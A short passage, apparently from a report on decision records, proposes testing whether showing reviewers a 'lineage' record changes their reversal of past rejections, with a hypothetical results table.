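The other test is whether the record changes a decision, and whether the change is right. The manufacturer could take 40 old rejections, 20 now known to be mistaken and 20 known to be sound. One group of reviewers would see only the risk notes, and another would also see the lineage. Suppose the results were as follows.

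| Reviewers saw | Mistaken rejections reversed | Sound rejections reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk note only | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Risk note and lineage | 11 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The lineage would then have corrected nine more mistakes and caused one new one. If reviewers with the lineage had reversed 11 of each kind, it would only have made them more suspicious, as the note about reprints did to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

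If the lineage changed almost nothing, the manufacturer could stop showing it to reviewers, but should first check whether anything else depends on the record, such as the repair of agents' memory or a legal duty to keep logs.
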